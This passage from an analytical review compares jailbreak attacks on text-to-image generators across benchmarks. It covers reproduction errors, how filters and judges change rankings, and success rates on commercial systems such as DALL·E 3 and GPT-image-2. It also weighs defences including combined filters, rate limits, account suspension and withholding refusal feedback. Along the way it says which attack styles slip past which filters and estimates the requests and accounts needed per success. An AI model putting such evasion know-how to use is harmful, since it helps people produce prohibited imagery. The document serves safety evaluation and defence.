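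Sheng and colleagues report an average error of 2.1% and a median of 0%. Both figures come from signed differences, so results that are too high cancel results that are too low. For example, PixJail's result was 7.9 percentage points above the published one for HTS-Attack, an evolutionary search, and 7.2 points below it for PGJ, which rewrites prompts with a language model. Without the signs, the average error is 3.8 points and the median is 1.7. The largest error is 16.1 points, for R2A, another method based on a language model.

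Most of the reproduced results are close to the published ones, especially where the original code was available. The seven attacks with public code had an average absolute error of 1.4 points, compared with 7.9 for the four without it. Sheng and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to details that papers often leave out, such as random seeds, filter versions and judge thresholds.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure uses the published result as a target. If the first result misses the target by more than a set tolerance, PixJail revises the program, runs it again and keeps the new version if its result is at least as close. For example, if a paper reports a 60% success rate and a correct reconstruction gives 50%, a revision that introduces a mistake but happens to give 58% would replace the correct version.

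An original paper may also report several figures that a reproduction could match. PixJail reproduced SneakyPrompt's 100% bypass rate, but the original experiments covered six filters, and the rate against one of them was 78.8%.

### The same attacks under common conditions

For the second test, Sheng and colleagues used the same prompts, filter and judge for every attack. Six of the eleven papers had originally tested their attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results can be compared directly with the new ones:

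| Attack | Measure in the original paper | Published result | PixJail, original conditions | PixJail, common conditions (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Bypass rate | 100% | 100% | 53.0% |
| JailFuzzer | Bypass rate | 100% | 100% | 50.3% |
| R2A | ASR-1 | 90% | 73.9% | 92.3% |
| HTS-Attack | Bypass rate | 81.5% | 89.4% | 64.1% |
| DiffZOO | ASR-1 | 59% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| DACA | ASR-1 | 30% | 28.3% | 94.5% |

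Testing the attacks under the same conditions almost reverses their published ranking. DACA, which has a language model describe a scene in separate parts, moves from last place to first, while SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer fall from joint first to the bottom. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.75.

Part of the reversal comes from the change of measure. PixJail's bypass rate counts every picture that passes the filter, while its attack success rate also requires a judge to find the content described in the target prompt. SneakyPrompt's fall from 100% to 53.0% therefore doesn't mean the rebuilt program became worse at passing filters.

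The change of measure can't explain DACA's rise, since both of its figures are attack success rates. Something else must have made the common test easier for it, such as the target prompts, the filter or the judge. The formula for success in the common test applies the filter only to the finished picture, which would help a method whose prompts often fail a text filter.

The common test gives no semantic consistency scores, query counts or computing times, so it can't show whether DACA's pictures kept more of the target's meaning than SneakyPrompt's, or which method needed less searching.

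### A second common benchmark

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) also compared attacks under common conditions, but filtered the prompts as well as the pictures. GPT-4o-mini checked each prompt, a smaller classifier checked the picture, and GPT-4o judged whether the picture was harmful. People then verified GPT-4o's judgments. The 400 target prompts covered several categories, whereas much of the earlier research concentrated on sexual content.

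Five attacks appear in both benchmarks. These are their results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | ASR in PixJail | Bypass rate in JailbreakDiffBench | ASR in JailbreakDiffBench | ASR verified by people | Pictures that matched the target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 95.0% | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 30.0% |
| PGJ | 69.6% | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 37.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 59.7% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 58.4% |
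| SneakyPrompt | 54.7% | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 30.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.3% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 35.0% |

On the same generator, DACA succeeded 95.0% of the time in one benchmark and 8.25% in the other, but it ranked first in both, and Ring-A-Bell ranked last in both. Ring-A-Bell is meant to bring back concepts that developers have removed from a generator. Jin and colleagues think its odd tokens made its prompts easy for a language model to detect.

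DACA got 228 of its 400 prompts through both filters, but only 33 of those produced a harmful picture. MMA-Diffusion got only 19 through, and all 19 produced one. Judged by bypass rate alone, DACA would look twelve times as effective as MMA-Diffusion, but its attack success rate was less than twice as high.

Human verification lowered the success rate by at most half a percentage point, or two prompts out of 400, for any of the seven generators in the results. Jin and colleagues write that annotators often did not confirm the pictures as harmful, but according to their figures, most of the loss had already occurred when the model judge assessed the pictures.

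Jin and colleagues formally define a successful attack as one whose picture also matches the target prompt, but their reported success rates leave out this condition. They report the share of matching pictures separately, as judged by GPT-4o, but not how many pictures were both harmful and faithful to the prompt. Requiring both would probably have lowered their success rates.

The two measures of consistency also give different rankings. MMA-Diffusion produced the highest share of matching pictures on all seven generators according to GPT-4o, but came second to last on all seven by a similarity score from BLIP, another model trained on images and text. The BLIP scores for all attacks and generators fall between 4.73 and 5.50, so they may be of little use for judging which details survived. MMA-Diffusion's high share may also partly reflect selection, if only pictures from the few prompts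 that passed the text filter were compared.

### Prompts, generators and judges

Results from a shared test depend on how its designers chose the target prompts. Five of the eleven original experiments that PixJail reproduced used I2P, a public collection of about 4,700 supposedly risky prompts. Jin and colleagues had people relabel it and found that 36.3% of the prompts were harmless or had nothing to do with image safety. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports that only 32.0% of the images generated from I2P contained risky content. Harmless prompts raise a bypass rate, because they contain nothing for a filter to block, and lower an attack success rate, because the resulting images are unlikely to contain the content that counts as a success. Studies often use only a selected part of I2P, so the effect on any one study may be smaller.

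Sheng and colleagues suggest that better generators may be easier to attack. In their common test, the average success rate was 63.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 64.8% on version 1.5 and 72.8% on SDXL. (The averages in their text are slightly higher because they leave out two of the eleven attacks.) *T2I-RiskyPrompt* offers some support, since without any attack or added filter, 79.0% of its prompts produced a risky picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92.3% did on Stable Diffusion 3. More capable generators follow instructions more closely, including instructions to make prohibited pictures.

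*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested its prompts on two recent models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those that did not produce the intended content, which gave both generators an advantage from the start. In JailbreakDiffBench, the five attacks succeeded on average about 4% to 5% of the time on every generator, and less often on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A strict text filter may hide differences between generators because it blocks most attacks before the generator runs.

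Changing the judge can also change the ranking. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested four methods on a safeguarded version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. With one model as judge, the two best methods were FLIRT, which succeeded 33.3% of the time, and AdvPIE, at 30.5%. With another judge, FLIRT succeeded 24.1% of the time and AdvPIE 24.7%. That 0.6-point gap is too small to show that AdvPIE is better, but switching judges lowered both methods' rates by more than the two differed under either judge.

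### Results on commercial generators

The attacks did far worse on a commercial system, GPT-image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. All eleven attacks in PixJail's common test succeeded less than 4% of the time, averaging 1.7%. OpenAI reported a rate of 1.09% for its later Images 2.5 model, but its test involved no search and used its own definition of a violation.

Sheng and colleagues kept the attack settings from the original papers, which had mostly targeted versions of Stable Diffusion, so their low success rates on GPT-image-2 show only how well older attacks carry over to a new system. An attack designed for GPT-image-2 could do better. *RISE*, whose method revises its approach as it goes, reports human-verified success rates of up to 13% on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-image-2. These results come from the team that developed the attack.

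Zheng and colleagues tested JANUS and five other attacks on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. With eight images allowed per adversarial prompt, JANUS had a success rate of 3.39% on DALL·E 3 and 2.59% on Midjourney. No other method exceeded 2.2% on either system. The paper's text also gives a rate of 6.20% for JANUS on Midjourney, which covers only prompts that had passed the text filter.

The DALL·E 3 result is uncertain because, as on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the reported rate doesn't match the product of the two shares that should give it. For JANUS, that product is

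12.98% × 12.62% ≈ 1.64%

or less than half of the reported 3.39%. In a separate test of the method's components, the same full version succeeded 1.39% of the time. A change in OpenAI's filters between the two tests could account for some of the difference, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

These rates also allow a rough estimate of how many requests each success takes. Suppose a prompt blocked by the text filter takes one request and every other prompt takes eight. JANUS would then average 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 8 ≈ 1.9 requests per adversarial prompt on DALL·E 3. That is about 56 requests per success at the reported rate, or 116 at 1.64%. Neither figure includes the queries used to find the prompts, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

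The pictures also matched the targets less closely. JANUS's average CLIP score was 0.37 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.47 on SDXL, but 0.24 on DALL·E 3 and 0.23 on Midjourney. The other five methods scored between 0.14 and 0.21 on the two commercial systems. All the commercial averages are below the threshold of 0.26 that some studies use, though Zheng and colleagues may have used a different encoder. They required a successful picture to contain prohibited content but not to reach a minimum CLIP score, so some of the successes may have lost much of the target's meaning.

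### When the unaltered request already works

A high success rate on a commercial system may be due only in small part to the attack. *PC²* (2026) tested politically controversial requests on several commercial systems. On Google's Nano Banana Pro, 76.67% of the unaltered requests succeeded, and rewriting them raised the rate by 8.75 percentage points, to 85.42%. If every request that worked unaltered also worked after rewriting, the attack succeeded on 8.75 / 23.33 ≈ 37.5% of the requests that had failed unaltered, which are the only ones that count as target prompts by the usual definition.

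*FVH-Bench* gives a more extreme example, using requests for images that look innocuous but could help someone cause harm, with no adversarial rewriting. Eleven current generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT-image-2 refused 5.38%, and its pictures fitted the prompts best, averaging 4.64 out of 5. The same system resisted nearly all the attacks in PixJail, so a filter can block most requests for some kinds of content and few for others. The attack success rate below 4% in PixJail therefore applies only to the kinds of request tested there.

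Testing unaltered requests as a baseline can show how much the search adds to the success rate. *TYPO* (2026) includes this baseline in its tests of four commercial generators. It also reports the number of iterations next to the success rate, which can show how long the search took.

### Why commercial results are hard to interpret

Commercial companies disclose little about how their filters work. Sheng and colleagues note that they could see only whether GPT-image-2 had blocked a request, so they could not determine why a reproduction failed. A language model might have rejected the prompt, a classifier might have blocked the picture, or the generator's training might have kept it from drawing the content. If the language model alone caused the failure, one can infer little from it about what the generator can draw or what the image classifier can detect.

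Companies can also change a system without announcing it. *PC²* lists rapid changes to models and the software behind them as a limitation of its results. If a team tests one attack in May and another in June, and the company tightens its filter in between, the second attack will look worse even if the two are equally good. If the team alternated between the attacks on the same days, any change would affect both. Sending a fixed set of control prompts at the start and end could reveal a change, but not its cause.

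A company may also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. The researcher then sees the submitted prompt and the picture, but not the rewritten prompt that produced the picture. If the target is a cat asleep on a red sofa and the picture shows an empty sofa, either the adversarial prompt or the company's rewriting may have lost the cat. Semantic drift measured on such a system combines both effects.

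Some newer systems add more hidden steps. *OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies image agents, in which a language model divides a request into several tasks and sends each to a different tool. One tool might draw the background and another add an object, so the final picture depends on the language model's plan as well as the prompt. Each tool may have its own safeguards, while nothing checks the whole sequence.

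Image filters can also make the remaining pictures less faithful on average, because the pictures that show the prohibited content most clearly are the easiest to detect. This may partly explain JANUS's lower CLIP scores on commercial systems, as may rewriting and differences between the generators.

The number of images per request varies. Midjourney returns at least four for each prompt, so Zheng and colleagues could not calculate a success rate for a single image. Four images from one request may also take less time and money than four separate requests, and a query count doesn't measure that difference.

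### Checking prompts

Companies can raise the cost of a search by blocking more of the candidates. For text filters, JailbreakDiffBench provides the most useful comparison, because it also measures how many harmless prompts each filter blocks. It used 3,750 ordinary prohibited prompts, 2,000 produced with MMA-Diffusion and 10,000 harmless ones:

| Text filter | All prohibited prompts blocked | Original MMA-Diffusion prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
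|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 15.6% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Trained text classifier | 83.5% | 98.1% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 70.7% | 0.14% |
| Google's moderation service | 75.9% | 83.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given examples | 76.6% | 97.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 90.8% | 99.1% | 54.8% |

Most of the filters caught optimised prompts more often than ordinary prohibited ones. The trained classifier blocked about 77% of the ordinary prompts, and OpenAI's service blocked about 30%. A 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues described safeguards as less successful against adversarial prompts that avoid explicit words, but the newer results suggest that this depends on the attack. A language model can flag MMA-Diffusion's odd fragments as suspicious even when the prompt contains no forbidden word. When the researchers removed the fragments that aren't dictionary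 words, detection fell to 84.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 87.5% for GPT-4o. Fluent rewrites may be even harder to detect.

Filters that block harmless prompts can considerably harm legitimate users. OpenAI's users create roughly 4 billion images a week. If each image came from one harmless prompt, a filter that blocked 0.14% of them would refuse 5.6 million requests a week, and one that blocked 6.7% would refuse 268 million. GPT-4o, used as a filter without examples, would refuse more than half of all requests, which would make the service almost unusable.

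Real false-alarm rates may be higher for people whose work comes close to a prohibited subject. *InGuard* (2026) points out that most safety benchmarks contain only risky prompts. Six-CD also includes harmless ones, but they do not specifically test cases near the boundary. For a filter that blocks images of cats, a prompt about a lynx or a cat-shaped teapot would be a better test of how often it wrongly blocks honest users than a prompt about a bowl of fruit.

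Combining filters helps less than their separate results suggest. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 79.0% of the prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* produced a risky picture without a filter:

| Filter | Prompts that still produced a risky picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% |
| Q16 image classifier | 51.0% |
| All four | 8.9% |

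If the four filters had made independent mistakes, only about 1.4% of the prompts would have succeeded against all of them. The actual figure was more than six times as high, so the filters tended to miss the same prompts. The other three filters together improved on the keyword list by only three percentage points, at least before anyone tried to evade the list.

The case for using several filters is stronger when someone is trying to get past them. In the same benchmark's tests with five attacks, MMA-Diffusion got past the keyword list in many categories but was the least successful of the five against the text classifier. Methods that rewrite prompts with a language model did better against the classifier. When a system uses both filters, an attacker has to find a prompt that passes both, which rules out many candidates that would pass only one. Some attacks still succeeded against the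 combination.

### Checking the finished picture

An image filter can catch a prohibited picture even if the prompt looked harmless. If a new filter blocks a share d of the pictures that would otherwise have been successes, the number of requests per success rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − d)

This assumes that the search can't learn to avoid the new filter, and that pictures from adversarial prompts are as easy to detect as those in the benchmark. Applied to the image filters in JailbreakDiffBench, it gives:

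| Image filter | Prohibited pictures blocked | Harmless pictures blocked | Increase in requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 7.4 times |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 2.2 times |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 1.8 times |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 1.7 times |
| Azure's moderation service | 21.4% | 0.12% | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.30% | 1.04 times |

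Adding GPT-4o as a filter would raise the number of requests a search needs per success from 110 to about 810. The estimate for OpenAI's moderation service is not a measure of OpenAI's image generators, which also use other safety models.

GPT-4o blocked prohibited pictures most often and still raised fewer false alarms than the three smaller filters. However, it requires extra computation for every picture, and almost all pictures are harmless. Filters can also be slow. LlavaGuard took 12.6 seconds per picture in the benchmark, about twice the six seconds that OpenAI's Images 2.6 needs to generate one, while Multihead Detector took 0.2 seconds.

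Clearer instructions can improve a filter without replacing its model. In *FVH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% at identifying harmful pictures with a general safety policy and 90.8% with instructions that divided the judgement into separate conditions.

Concept erasure can also affect ordinary users, because the changed generator may draw everything less well. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* compared nine methods of suppressing content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model's CLIP score was 30.97 on a scale of 0 to 100. It fell to 25.08 with MACE, one of the stronger methods, but only to 30.48 with TRCE. A large loss of quality is therefore avoidable, although no method was best for every kind of content.

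### Rate limits and suspended accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, which slows an attack without changing how many requests it needs to succeed. Under a hypothetical limit of 50 requests a day, TCBS-Attack's roughly 1,000 to 3,000 queries per success would take 20 to 60 days on one account. JailFuzzer, which averaged fewer than five queries against most filters, could finish a search in a day. MMA-Diffusion does its whole search on a surrogate encoder, so the limit would apply only to tests of the finished prompt.

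Rate limits mainly slow searches that need many responses from the target, and splitting a search across ten accounts cuts the delay to a tenth. Lower limits would slow these searches more but would inconvenience designers and businesses that legitimately generate hundreds of pictures a day.

Suspending accounts is more selective because it can depend on refusals. Suppose that a company suspends an account after ten refusals. In JANUS's test on DALL·E 3, the text filter blocked 87% of the adversarial prompts, so an account would last for about 10 / 0.87 ≈ 11.5 prompts. At a success rate of 3.39%, each account would produce about 0.39 successes, so each success would take about 2.6 accounts. At 1.64%, each success would take about 5.3 accounts. Refusals during the search for adversarial prompts would raise both account totals.

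The same rule could punish honest users. With a filter that blocks 6.7% of harmless prompts, a user would reach the tenth false alarm after about 150 prompts on average. With a false-alarm rate of 0.14%, it would take more than 7,000. A rule based on the share of recent requests refused separates attackers from honest users better, since their refusal rates, 87% and 6.7%, are far apart. However, an illustrator of medical textbooks or horror stories may get many false alarms in a row, so a warning or a human review before suspension would reduce the harm.

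### Refusals that reveal less

A company can also give the searcher less information. The clearest evidence that this makes attacks harder comes from experiments with OptJail and TCBS-Attack. Without the text filter's feedback, OptJail needed about four times as many attempts per success, and the share of TCBS-Attack's prompts that passed the filter fell by almost half. Neither experiment tested a commercial company's refusal messages, and a service that already gives no reasons for its refusals has less to gain.

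OrchJail uses even an unexplained refusal to choose what to change next. After a refusal, it tries to make the prompt more acceptable to the safeguards, and after a picture that misses the target, it tries to restore the meaning. It also reads the record of which tools the agent used and what the agent sent to each. Hiding that record would remove part of the feedback without affecting people who only want the picture, but developers use such records to debug their applications.

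When a system returns a harmless picture instead of a refusal, the searcher has to examine the picture to find out whether the attempt worked, and can't easily tell whether a safeguard intervened or the prompt lost its meaning. This adds calls to a judge but may not add many queries, because many search programs already judge each picture.

Vague responses make mistakes harder for honest users to correct. Someone who asks for a cat-shaped teapot and gets a plain one doesn't know whether the system misunderstood the request or a filter objected to the word "cat". They may try again several times, which uses up their allowance and the company's computing time. Researchers auditing the system have the same difficulty, as Sheng and colleagues found with GPT-image-2. One compromise is to explain refusals through an appeal process, so that honest users can get wrong decisions corrected without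 giving an automated search immediate feedback.
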